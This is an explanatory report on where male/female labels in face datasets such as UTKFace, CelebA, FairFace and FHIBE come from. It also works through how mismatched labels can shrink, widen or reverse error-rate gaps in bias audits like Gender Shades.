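A team that collects pictures from the web usually has no document to copy the label from, but it often knows who is pictured. It can take the label from the person's name, a title such as "Ms", the pronouns in a biography, or a profile page. Labels for the actors in the Indian Movie Face Database came from IMDb, and the better-known IMDB-WIKI dataset also relied on web profiles. Labels in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark were based on names, titles and the person's appearance in the photograph. Family101, a collection of celebrity families, has labels such as "daughter" and "husband", which Scheuerman and colleagues count as gender labels because anyone could train a gender classifier on them.

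Whoever wrote the profile chose the label. If the writer followed what the person has said publicly, the label is a second-hand report of gender identity, probably a fairly accurate one for celebrities, who tend to correct mistakes about themselves. If the writer went by a photograph, the label records the category the writer perceived. Users of the dataset cannot tell which of these a given label is.

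A first name is weaker evidence of gender than a profile. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, so software that infers gender from first names also needs data on where the person comes from. Its errors are likely to cluster in countries whose names are rare in its reference list. An audit that compares countries could then show differences caused by the list rather than by the system being audited.

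Profiles also describe people, but the labels in a dataset are attached to individual pictures. Suppose an actor came out as a trans man in 2020 and his profile now calls him "he". A script that copies the profile will label a photograph from 2010 "male", although most viewers at the time would have said "female". That label is right if it is meant to record his gender identity as he understands it today, but wrong if it is meant to record how viewers perceive him in that photograph. A simpler error occurs when an image search for an actress returns a picture of her co-star. The label then describes someone who isn't in the picture, whether it is meant to record sex or gender.

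### Human viewers

Many creators ask people to label each face by looking at it, rather than using biographical information. Each viewer sees a picture and chooses from a list of options, usually two, so the label records the category the viewer perceived. Creators differ mainly in how many viewers they ask and how they handle disagreement.

For PubFig, a collection of pictures of public figures, three online workers judged each attribute, and the creators kept a label only if all three agreed. This process produced more than 125,000 labels in about a month. FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 faces intended to balance racial groups, also used three workers to judge each face's gender, but required only two to agree. For 10k US Adult Faces, twelve workers judged each of 2,222 faces.

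The rule for settling disagreements between viewers affects which faces end up in an audit. If each viewer has a 70% chance of calling an ambiguous face female, three independent viewers will all agree only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). A unanimity rule would therefore discard the label 63% of the time, while a majority rule would always keep it, as "female" in 78% of cases and "male" in 22%. Unanimity makes the dataset easier to classify than faces in real life, because it removes the faces that a gender classifier would also find difficult. Majority voting keeps those faces but gives some of them a label that another three viewers might have reversed. Publishing the individual votes would solve most of this problem, since an auditor could then analyse the disputed faces separately.

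A professional labelling company marked forty attributes, including "Male", as present or absent in each CelebA picture. There is no "Female" attribute, so people who use CelebA treat "not male" as female. In PubFig, Scheuerman and colleagues found the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but no plain label for women. Among the datasets in their survey that labelled individual pictures, only RAF-DB reported any labels that were neither male nor female. Its creators described 5% of the gender labels as "unsure". If that share is roughly typical for pictures from the web, datasets with only two options contain many forced guesses.

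When annotators can't see enough of a person, they guess from the surroundings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built *REVISE*, a tool that searches image datasets for skewed patterns, and ran it on Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs. Many people in those photographs are too small for an annotator to tell their gender. Annotators still labelled them male 69% of the time, especially on outdoor sports fields and in parks.

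The 69% is not an error rate, because nobody knows who these people were, and perhaps most of them were men. But an annotator who can't make out a person and still answers "male" is recording an expectation about who is on sports fields, and a system trained on that label will learn the same expectation. Wang and colleagues therefore advise caution with such labels. Close portraits leave much less room for this kind of guessing. It could still affect a face dataset if annotators saw the whole scene before someone cropped the pictures to the face, and the crop would then hide the clues they had used.

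Labels also depend on who assigns them. Haliburton and colleagues had participants label pictures of people of different sexes and ethnicities, and found that stereotypes influenced their decisions and that the labels varied with the labellers' own demographics. These findings don't show how often male/female labels are wrong, but they are a good reason for dataset creators to report who their annotators were, which takes almost no effort if they collect the information during labelling.

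### Automatic classifiers

The cheapest way to label faces is to run an existing gender classifier over the pictures and store its output as the label, sometimes after a person has checked it, as in UTKFace. The classifier was trained on earlier labels, which usually came from human viewers. Its output therefore imitates a perceived category, with the classifier's own mistakes added.

For IBM's Diversity in Faces, an automatic estimator gave each face a score between 0 and 1, and online workers separately labeled it male or female. The dataset was released with both results for each picture, so users can find where the two disagree. The score indicates which label the classifier favors, not how masculine or feminine a person is. A woman could get 0.5 simply because her photograph is blurred.

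Scheuerman and colleagues quote IBM's team as writing that their binary categories correspond to "biological sex". The team also warn that gender can mean psychological gender or social roles. The category they described as sex was a perceived one, because neither the estimator nor the online workers had any evidence about biology beyond what a face shows.

Labels from a classifier are particularly risky in an audit of another classifier. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 women, 100 of them with very short hair, and the labelling program marks 40 of those 100 as male. A second program that makes the same 40 mistakes will match every label, and the auditor will report no errors. A program that classifies all 1,000 women correctly will be recorded as making 40 errors, so the audit will rank it below the less accurate program. This is an extreme case, but programs trained on similar pictures probably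 share many of their mistakes.

Using a classifier to find suspicious labels is much safer than using it to create them. FairFace trained a model on its first round of labels, ran it on the same pictures, and manually rechecked those where the model and the label differed. This catches misclicks and careless labeling. It misses any face that the workers and the model get wrong in the same way, so the labels improve but are still people's judgments of the pictures.

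### Asking the person, or labelling the guess as a guess

Since 2021, several large companies have released datasets whose creators are much more explicit about what the label records. Some asked the people in the pictures to label themselves. Others still had viewers choose the labels but changed the options to describe how a person looks rather than a fact about them.

| Dataset | Who supplies the label | Options | Size |
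|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations (Meta, 2021) | The person in the video | Male, female, other | 3,011 people in about 45,000 videos |
| FHIBE (Sony, 2025) | The person in the picture | Pronouns, with choices beyond "she/her" and "he/him" | 1,981 people in 10,318 pictures |
| MIAP (Google, 2021) | An annotator | Predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine, unknown | 100,000 pictures |
| FACET (Meta, 2023) | Trained annotators | More stereotypically feminine, more stereotypically masculine, non-binary, unknown | About 50,000 people in 32,000 pictures |

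Meta paid people in several US states to talk on camera for its Casual Conversations dataset, and they reported their own age and gender. Trained annotators judged their skin tone, and Meta tells users which labels came from which source. A second version from 2023 has 5,567 paid participants from seven countries, who also reported their own gender.

Self-report removes the annotator, but the options "male" and "female" are as ambiguous here as they are in survey questions.

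FHIBE, which Sony's researchers described in *Nature* in 2025, avoids ambiguity about whether a label means sex or gender by asking people for their pronouns. But pronouns record how a person wants others to refer to them, which matches gender identity only approximately. Some nonbinary people use "she", and some women use "they". An audit with FHIBE can correctly report error rates for people who use "she/her". Reporting those as rates for "women" adds a fairly mild assumption, and reporting them as rates for "females" adds a bigger one.

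MIAP ("More Inclusive Annotations for People") is a new set of labels for part of Open Images, where REVISE found annotators guessing gender from sports fields and parks. The "unknown" option lets annotators avoid such guesses, if they use it. The label "predominantly feminine" is also narrower than "female" because it describes gender presentation as a viewer perceives it.

FACET's labels are similar, except that annotators could also choose "non-binary". Annotators can see that someone's presentation is neither clearly masculine nor clearly feminine, but they can't see whether the person is nonbinary, because that is a matter of identity. Many nonbinary people look conventionally masculine or feminine. A label such as "neither" or "mixed" would have described what annotators saw. An auditor should not report error rates for this group as error rates for nonbinary people.

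Asking people for their sex or gender costs more per person than having an annotator label their pictures, because the creators have to find participants, explain the project, obtain consent and pay them. NIST's four collections contain about 2,800 times as many people as the first version of Casual Conversations, whose participants gave their own labels. People in a web collection have usually not agreed to be in it, and part of the saving comes from not seeking their consent.

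Small samples also limit what an audit can detect. If 1% of FHIBE's participants were transgender, roughly the share in the US population, that would be about 20 people. A system that failed for 2 of those 20 would have a measured error rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. A dataset of this size is much better suited to comparing all the women with all the men. Dataset creators who want to study a small group have to recruit its members deliberately.

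Adding perceived labels to a self-report dataset would take little work. If three viewers labelled each of FHIBE's 1,981 participants, they would make fewer than 6,000 judgements, a tiny fraction of what FairFace required. An auditor could then count how often viewers disagree with the participants' own labels, and check whether a gender classifier fails on the same faces. Adding self-reported labels to CelebA or Open Images is close to impossible, because someone would have to find the people pictured and ask them.

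## The gender field in UTKFace

UTKFace contains more than 20,000 face images from the web, showing people aged 0 to 116. AICIP, a research group at the University of Tennessee, released it for non-commercial research. Each image contains one face. Users can download the original pictures or versions cropped to the face. Some originals show the upper body or the whole person, according to *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), which used the dataset to test an AI model.

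The labels are in the file names, which have the form `[age]_[gender]_[race]_[date&time].jpg`. For gender, 0 means male and 1 means female. Race runs from 0 to 4, for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others".

In the invented file name `31_1_3_20170115093042517.jpg`, the first three numbers mean that the person is 31, female and Indian. The last number means that AICIP collected the picture on 15 January 2017 at 09:30 and 42.517 seconds. It doesn't record when the photographer took the picture, so a portrait from 1960 could have the same date. The name also doesn't show who assigned the gender code 1.

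### Where the digit came from

According to AICIP's page, the group estimated age, gender and race "through the DEX algorithm", and a human annotator double-checked the results.

*Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016) describes DEX, short for Deep EXpectation, a program that estimates age from a picture of a face. DEX rotates the picture in small steps, keeps the angle at which a face detector scores highest, and crops the face with a 40% margin. A neural network then assigns a probability to each age from 0 to 100, and DEX multiplies each age by its probability and adds up the results. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for age 20, 0.3 for age 25 and 0.2 for age 30 give an estimate of 23.5 years. On the MORPH photographs, the best version was wrong by 2.68 years on average.

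This procedure doesn't output a gender. AICIP presumably used the same team's separate gender model, which has two outputs. The team lists no race model on its page, and its age model can't output an age above 100, although UTKFace has ages up to 116. So some of the labels must have come from a person or from a program other than the released DEX models.

The gender model accompanies a dataset called IMDB-WIKI and was almost certainly trained on it. According to their page *IMDB-WIKI*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool took IMDb's list of the 100,000 most popular actors and used a script to copy the name, date of birth, gender and pictures from each profile. They did much the same with Wikipedia, collecting 523,051 face images in total, 88% of them from IMDb.

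The team assumed that a picture with only one face probably shows the owner of the profile. They warn that they can't vouch for the ages, partly because many pictures are film stills and a film can take years to make. Film stills could also cause problems with the gender labels. If a male actor plays a woman, the still gets the label "male" from his profile, even if a viewer would label the face female.

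IMDB-WIKI codes gender the opposite way from UTKFace, with 0 for female and 1 for male. If AICIP used the gender model, it must have swapped the values. Anyone who merges the two datasets without swapping the values in one of them will reverse every gender label in that dataset.

*Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017), the paper that AICIP lists on its page, gives a different account. It describes 10,670 faces assembled to train a program that makes faces look older or younger. About 3,000 came from two existing datasets, and the other 7,670 came from Bing and Google searches for terms such as "baby", "boy" and "15 years old". For the faces found by searching, the team took age and gender from the caption or from an estimator by Levi and Hassner, a different program from DEX.

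This set is not called UTKFace in the paper, and the two clearly differ. Zhang and colleagues report an even split by gender, while *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that 59% of the faces in its UTKFace training portion were male. But some of the search results may well have ended up in UTKFace. If so, their labels could originally have come from captions.

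### What the digit can stand for

Of the five readings, only perceived category fits the field as a whole. AICIP describes no identity documents, no questions to the people pictured and no biological evidence, so the field can't be read as recorded sex, gender identity or sex. Hair and make-up probably influenced both the model and the annotator, but neither had the task of judging how masculine or feminine someone's presentation was, so the field doesn't measure gender expression either.

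The gender field in UTKFace can fairly be described as a perceived category. A classifier trained on celebrity profiles proposed each label, and one viewer checked it, with no option for "unsure". AICIP doesn't explain whether the annotator saw the program's answer before judging the face. That would matter, because an annotator who finds "male" already filled in next to a doubtful face has little reason to change it. The check probably caught obvious mistakes much better than it settled hard cases.

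AICIP calls the labels "ground truth" but says in the same sentence that they are estimates. "Ground truth" is the usual machine learning term for the reference values researchers use to score a system. The term is misleading here because it suggests that somebody established a fact about each person, and it encourages users to treat every disagreement with a label as the system's mistake.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) submitted 24,100 UTKFace images to Google's reverse image search to compare how it described people of different groups. They point out that the "ground truth" for gender consists of algorithmic predictions and that its two values leave out nonbinary people, but they used the labels anyway. That seems defensible for their question, since a search engine that receives only a picture can base its results only on how someone looks.

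### Infants and small children

For adults, the perceived category usually matches the other readings of the gender field. A match is much less certain for a baby, because babies have no beard, usually wear no make-up and may have hardly any hair.

AICIP gives no breakdown by age, but each file name starts with the age, so anyone with the files can count the small children. Published figures give only a rough upper limit. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) sampled 10% of the images of people aged 25 to 65 and got 1,505, so about 15,000 UTKFace images must fall in that age range. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (Teru and Chakraborty, 2019) puts the whole dataset at 23,070 images. That leaves about 8,000 images, or a third, of people younger than 25 or older than 65, only some of whom are small children. Zhang and colleagues spread their smaller set evenly over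 ten age groups, so it would have contained about 1,070 faces of children aged 0 to 5.

*Recognition and Sex Categorization of Adults' and Children's Faces* (2000) tested how well people can tell a child's sex from the face alone. Wild, Barrett and colleagues photographed children aged 7 to 10 and adults in their twenties, and cropped the pictures to remove clothes and most of the hair. Twenty undergraduates then judged the sex of ten faces of each kind. The researchers scored their accuracy with A′, which corrects for a habit of favouring one answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

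The students scored 1.0 on adult faces and 0.77 on children's faces. For a viewer who favours neither answer, 0.77 corresponds to about 68% correct. A second group of students got almost the same scores. In a later study, *Sex Categorization of Faces*, children and adults judged the pictures and were correct for 71% of child faces and 97% of adult faces.

Infants' sex seems even harder to judge from their faces. Tskhay and Rule (2016), in *People Automatically Extract Infants' Sex from Faces*, collected 100 pictures of White babies aged 1 to 24 months from websites where parents had shared them, then cropped each picture to the face and removed the colour. In a pilot test, 23 people scored 0.70, which corresponds to roughly 63% correct. Kaminski, Méary and colleagues (2011), in *Is it a he or a she?*, showed adults the faces of four-day-old newborns, and Tskhay and Rule cite that study among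 several in which viewers did better than chance. So a baby's face contains some information about sex, but far too little for a reliable label.

People in the experiments on adult figures tended to answer "male" when unsure. Wild and colleagues found that this tendency was stronger for children's faces than for adults', so annotators probably mislabel girls more often than boys.

An annotator who could see the original picture would have had more cues, such as a dress, a hairband or a toy. Parents usually choose these knowing the child's sex. Without such cues, people are easy to sway. Tskhay and Rule describe a study by Stern and Karraker in which babies wore gender-neutral clothes, and viewers' impressions often followed the label the experimenters had given the baby. A program's guess could similarly sway an annotator who is checking it against a picture of a baby in a white romper suit.

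Captions could make some of the labels considerably better. A parent who posts a picture of "our baby boy" knows the child's sex, so a label copied from that caption is a second-hand report of sex and is probably more accurate than any judgement of the face. But UTKFace file names don't show whether a label came from a caption or a program's guess. If 1,000 of the small children were labelled from cropped faces alone, by viewers who were right 68% of the time, 320 labels would be wrong. The number would be much lower with clothes and captions, but AICIP's description doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

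UTKFace has no code for "unknown" gender, but MIAP, Google's set of labels for everyday photographs, does. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) reports that MIAP's creators automatically set gender presentation to "unknown" for everyone whose age presentation was "young". This probably discards many usable labels for older children, but it avoids recording guesses about the gender of babies.

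### Corrections and new names

AICIP asks users to report anything inaccurate, but its page gives no error rate. Teru and Chakraborty say they corrected "a few wrongly labelled images" by hand, but they don't say how many or whether the mistakes were in age, gender or race. Any gender label they changed still reflects a viewer's judgement.

Their results don't show the error rate either. Their simplest gender classifier matched the label on 89.5% of 2,370 test images, which leaves about 250 mismatches. Some of these could be due to wrong labels, and the classifier could also have matched other labels that were wrong. It would take little work to get a better estimate. Three people could independently relabel a random sample of 1,000 faces without seeing the existing labels, to measure how often viewers disagree with the field.

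Users can also change what the field seems to mean by renaming it. The file name stores the field only as a digit, so whoever writes the program to read it chooses the column heading. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* reports its UTKFace results by "gender presentation", with the values masculine and feminine. Another user could call the column "sex". Under either name, the digit still records the same judgement of the same picture.

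"Gender presentation" is close to what a viewer can see. "Sex" is a worse term because it suggests evidence that AICIP never describes collecting. Wild and colleagues had better grounds for using "sex" because they took the children's photographs themselves and compared viewers' answers with each child's sex.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use UTKFace for bias audits. Khazaie and colleagues published FairLens in September 2026 to test AI models that process images and text. They showed eight models 855 faces labelled male and 650 labelled female, and asked 69 questions about each, on hiring, law and healthcare. Many of the questions, such as whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, could not be answered from the picture, so the right response was "Cannot tell".

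Khazaie and colleagues used the supplied labels unchanged and list the binary gender scheme as a limitation. Their main result is the share of sound answers, which ranged from 93.8% for the best model to 21.9% for the worst, and calculating it doesn't require gender labels. Gender labels matter only in comparisons between groups, such as how often a model gives men and women an unfavourable answer. The age limits, which they chose to suit the professional, legal and clinical scenarios, also exclude all the children, whose gender labels are the least reliable.

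The label matters more in audits of gender classifiers, where predictions are also scored against it. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues used it this way in *CIFA* (August 2026). They trained classifiers on UTKFace, CelebA and FairFace and looked for combinations of demographic group and image quality, such as poor lighting, where accuracy drops.

Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained the same type of classifier separately on UTKFace, FairFace and a new dataset of their own. For each racial group they report true-positive rates. The female rate is the share of faces labelled female that the classifier also calls female, and the male rate works the same way. The model trained on UTKFace had these rates:

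| Group | Female rate | Male rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| Black | 0.550 | 0.925 | 0.738 |
| East Asian | 0.882 | 0.701 | 0.792 |
| Indian | 0.760 | 0.890 | 0.825 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.865 | 0.650 | 0.758 |

The classifier misidentified 45% of the Black faces labelled female as male, but only 7.5% of the Black faces labelled male as female. For the two Asian groups, the errors were mostly in the opposite direction. In this table, the error rate is higher for female faces than for male ones only in the Black and Indian groups, although Bahiru and colleagues write in their summary that the models misclassify female faces more often. Averaging the two error rates within each group makes the differences between groups much smaller. Much of the difference therefore lies in which label the classifier tends to assign, and less in how well it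 tells the faces apart.

Age shows a similar pattern. For children aged 3 to 9, the UTKFace model's rates were 0.850 for girls and 0.650 for boys, so it tended to label children "female", whereas the people in Wild and colleagues' experiment tended to label them "male". For people aged 60 to 69, the model tended towards "male", with rates of 0.680 for women and 0.935 for men. This may be because the classifier associates smooth skin with women, though the audit doesn't test this.

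Some details of the audit are hard to reconcile with the dataset. UTKFace has a single code for Asian, so the separate rows for East Asian and Southeast Asian faces need race labels from another source, and Bahiru and colleagues don't make clear which test images they used for the table. They also report that UTKFace lacks people aged 0 to 2 and over 70, while AICIP gives the range as 0 to 116. The rates are good evidence that this classifier's results differ between racial groups, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the gaps.

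Bahiru and colleagues attribute the gaps to the mix of people in the training data. A model trained on their new, more evenly mixed dataset, BalancedFace, had rates of 0.721 and 0.735 for Black faces. This supports their explanation, but they didn't check the gender labels, and mislabelled Black women in UTKFace could have contributed to the original gap. BalancedFace combines images from FairFace, UTKFace and other collections, so it contains the same perceived categories unless they relabelled the UTKFace images.

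## How a mismatched label changes the result of a bias audit

A mismatched label can shrink, widen or reverse an error-rate gap, or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on what the auditor uses the label for and whether the system tends to fail for the people whose labels don't match.

### Construct validity and slippage

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend that computer scientists use the social sciences' vocabulary for this problem. An operationalization is the procedure that turns a construct into recorded values. If an auditor studies gender identity using annotators' labels, gender identity is the construct and the annotators' judgement is the operationalization. Construct validity is the degree to which the recorded values are meaningful and useful measurements of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and stress that it is always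 a matter of degree.

The labels in most face datasets have face validity, which requires only that they look plausible. Convergent validity, which is agreement with other measurements of the same construct, is easy to misjudge. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores from two crime-risk models will agree if both models count arrests instead of crimes, but that doesn't make arrests a good measure of crime. Two teams of annotators will likewise agree on the labels for most faces, which is good evidence of how viewers perceive the faces but weak evidence of how the people identify.

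A measure lacks discriminant validity when its values reflect something other than the construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Only 18% of the selected patients were Black, because Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less than white patients with similar needs. A male/female label that follows hair length has the same defect if the auditor means to study sex, but much less so if the aim is to study how viewers perceive people.

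Such problems are hard to notice because of slippage, which Albert and Delano (2022) define in *Sex Trouble* as "the free substitution of sex for gender and gender for sex", along with the presumption that the two are equivalent. None of the machine learning studies they read that were based on hospital records explained how the hospital had gathered its sex data. A 2017 study reported that "gender" helped predict suicide attempts, although the hospital system had only started collecting gender identity that year. A Spanish study of COVID-19 patients apparently took sex from the records, then discussed both ovarian hormones and women's childcare duties as explanations for its results.

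Either explanation could be right. This kind of slippage makes an explanation look better supported than it is, but it doesn't change the figures, because every patient stays in the same column. The figures change only when someone assigns people different values.

### When the label only sorts people into groups

Suppose an auditor of a face recognition system wants to compare women with men by gender identity but has only viewers' labels. Let W be the system's true error rate for women and M its true error rate for men. Let p be the share of people labelled female who identify as men, and q the share of people labelled male who identify as women. Assume that a woman labelled male has the same chance of an error as any other woman, and that the same holds for men labelled female.

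Each labelled group is then a mixture, and its error rate is a weighted average:

- Labelled female: (1 − p)W + pM
- Labelled male: qW + (1 − q)M

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the observed gap:

(1 − p − q) × (W − M)

If the true error rates are 10% for women and 4% for men, and 3% of the people labeled women are men (p) and 1% of the people labeled men are women (q), the observed error rates are 9.82% for the group labeled women (0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 4) and 4.06% for the group labeled men (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4). The auditor reports a gap of 5.76 points instead of 6, or a ratio of 2.42 instead of 2.5. The 0.24-point difference hardly matters in practice, because with 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 2.2 points either way.

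*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves this result for a general class of fairness measures and uses it to train systems on unreliable labels. To keep the true gap within 6 points, for example, a designer would need to keep the gap in the mislabelled data within 5.76 points.

Both p and q depend on the sizes of the groups as well as the annotator's accuracy. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives the same shrinkage and makes this dependence explicit. Suppose viewers mislabel 2% of women and 2% of men. In a dataset with 1,000 of each, p and q are both 2%, and a 6-point gap again appears as 5.76 points. In a dataset with 100 women and 1,900 men, viewers label 98 women and 38 men "female", so p is 28% and the same gap appears as 4.3 points.

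Mislabelling can also make a system's error rates appear to differ between races. Albert and Delano note that race affects how others gender a person, so p and q may well differ between racial groups. Suppose the system fails for 10% of women and 4% of men among both Black and white people. Let p and q be 3% and 1% for white people, as before, but 1% and 15% for Black people. The audit would then show a gap between women and men of 5.76 points for white people and 5.04 points for Black people, and an error rate of 4.06% for white men and 4.90% for Black men. The auditor would report that the system works worse for Black men than for white men, although the whole difference comes from the labels.

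### When label errors and system errors go together

The assumption behind the formula is often false. A dim, blurred photograph can mislead an annotator and also cause the recognition system to fail, so the system may fail far more often on mislabelled people than on correctly labelled ones.

Suppose a system makes 100 errors on 1,000 women and 40 on 1,000 men, and annotators mislabel 30 people in each direction. The formula predicts that the true gap of 6 percentage points will appear as 5.64. But if the system fails for all 30 mislabelled women and none of the mislabelled men, each labelled group has 70 errors and the gap disappears. If it fails for all 30 mislabelled men and none of the mislabelled women, the group labelled female has 130 errors and the group labelled male has 10, so the gap appears as 12 points. Real datasets will fall between these extremes, but in this example a 3%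 label error is compatible with any observed gap from zero to twice the true one.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, use this dependence to explain why a US regulator's method seemed to exaggerate racial disparities in lending. The regulator had estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. In the paper's simplest example, a bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The advantaged group makes up 70 of the 100 people in the rich neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for that group and 30% for the other. An analyst who assigns each person the majority race of their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%. The gap grows from 40 points to 100 because the neighbourhood determines both the label and the loan.

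Hair length could play the same role in a face dataset. If annotators use long hair as a cue for "female", and long hair also covers part of the face, hair length affects both the label and the system's errors.

More accurate gender labels don't always make a bias audit more accurate. Awasthi and colleagues trained a program to predict who in a census dataset had a high income, and used seven other programs to predict each person's gender. The true gap between women and men in the share of high earners the income program identified was 11.5 percentage points. The seven gender programs had similar accuracy, between 82.7% and 84.5%, but their labels produced gaps from 10.3 to 20.5 points, and the least accurate program's gap was closest to the true one.

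An auditor who knows the shrinkage factor can divide the observed gap by it. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on data about football players, with nationality guessed from names. Label errors and prediction errors were close to independent in that data, and the correction reduced the average error in the estimated gap from 8.3 points to 4.6. On the census data, where the two kinds of error were clearly related, the uncorrected estimate was more accurate. Few auditors of face systems could attempt the correction, because Scheuerman and colleagues found that dataset creators rarely describe how they assigned their labels, let alone how often the labels are wrong.

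### When the label is also the right answer

A mismatch between a person's identity and the label viewers give them changes what counts as an error in an audit of a gender classifier. Suppose a dataset shows 1,000 people who identify as women, and viewers read 10 of them as men. A classifier outputs "male" for those 10 and for 20 others. If the audit scores by identity, the classifier makes 30 errors in 1,000, or 3.0%. If it scores by the viewers' label, the classifier makes 20 errors among the 990 people labelled female, or 2.0%, and the other 10 count as correctly classified men.

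If the audit also includes 1,000 men, all of whom viewers read as men, and the classifier calls 25 of them female, the result depends on which label is used. Scored by identity, the classifier does worse on women, with an error rate of 3.0% against 2.5% for men. Switching to the viewers' label changes the label of ten of the 2,000 people, which is enough to reverse the finding, with error rates of 2.5% for men and 2.0% for women.

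Moving the 10 women to the male column makes the classifier look better on women relative to men, whatever it outputs for them. If it classifies one of them as male, moving her removes an error from the women's total. If it classifies her as female, moving her adds an error to the men's total. With groups of equal size, women's apparent disadvantage shrinks by about one percentage point for every 1% of women whom viewers read as men, and grows by about one point for every 1% of men whom viewers read as women.

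Viewers seem to mistake women for men more often than men for women. If they made both mistakes equally often, the gap between the system's error rates for women and men would stay roughly the same, even though both rates might change. Austrian interviewers in the European Social Survey mislabeled 6.5% of women and 1.3% of men. At those rates, scoring by the viewers' label would make women's disadvantage look about 5 points smaller than scoring by identity would.

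A shop that wants to know how often its software will address women customers as "sir" needs the 3.0% score, while a researcher who wants to know how closely the software's labels match human viewers' judgments needs the 2.0% score. The 10 women could be transgender people, for whom gender classifiers have higher error rates, or other women whom viewers misjudge.

Research on other kinds of data has found similar effects. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) uses data from COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending, to show that when recorded outcomes are biased, the true gap between racial groups can be the reverse of the observed one. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) flipped correct labels and measured the change in calibration error, the mismatch between a system's confidence and how often it is right.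 At the same level of label error, the percentage change was on average 1.5 times larger for the minority group than for the majority.

According to *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), a designer who tries to remove a gap by equalizing error rates on the recorded answers can still leave them unequal on the true answers if the recorded answers are wrong more often in one group. If the recorded answers are wrong equally often in every group, equal error rates on them do imply equal error rates on the true answers.

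### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. Its Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled gender from names, titles and appearance. A dermatologist assigned the final skin type labels.

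Gender Shades says "we use the sex labels of 'male' and 'female' to define gender classes" because the existing benchmarks and products used those values. It also says that the labels in its own benchmark mark people perceived as women or men, and it objects that none of the companies documents whether its product classifies gender identity or biological sex. The paper describes one column in terms of sex, gender and perception, but it is unusually open about doing so.

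| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 21.3% | 0.7% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 20.3% | 5.6% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of wrong answers among the faces that a classifier called female. Their figures instead fit the share of faces labelled female that the classifier called male. If so, Face++ called about 93 of 271 darker-skinned women male and 2 of 318 darker-skinned men female. It would then be right about 178 of the 180 darker-skinned people it called female, or 99%. This matches the 98.8% that the paper lists as the true positive rate, so the paper seems to have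 swapped the names of the two measures.

Replacing "female" with "perceived as a woman" does not change any of the error rates. All three products' outputs still differ from the labels most often for darker-skinned women, and the overall accuracies of 88% to 94% do not show this.

The main finding would also hold if a modest number of labels were wrong. IBM's product classified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women as male. If 3 of those 94 were really men, the error rate would fall from 34.7% to 34.0%. Labelling mistakes could explain the whole result only if the annotators had mislabelled dozens of public figures whose names and titles they could check. The smallest error rates are much more sensitive to wrong labels. The benchmark has about 385 lighter-skinned men, so 0.3% is one face and 0.8% is three, and two or three wrong labels could change how the companies rank on that group.

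Names and titles probably also made the audit stricter. A woman whom viewers mistake for a man would still have "Ms" in front of her name, so her label is closer to her gender identity than a judgement based on the photograph alone. Annotators who saw only the photographs might have labelled some of the misclassified women "male", which would have lowered the measured error rate for women.

Conclusions about biological sex are harder to support, because nobody measured a biological trait and the error rates can't separate the effects of anatomy from those of styling. The benchmark also can't show how well the products work for transgender people, because it doesn't identify any.

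### Audits with inferred or missing labels

Many large face datasets have no male/female labels, so auditors often get them from a classifier. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) gives face detection as an example of a task where this produces unreliable groups.

*Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, October 2025) extends the mixing formula to any number of groups, such as combinations of age, ethnicity and gender. The error in a group's observed rate depends on how many people from other groups are labelled as members and how much those groups' true rates differ from its own. An auditor who knows how often the classifier gives each label to members of each true group can recover the true rates with a matrix calculation. The recovered rates are noisier when the classifier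 is less accurate.

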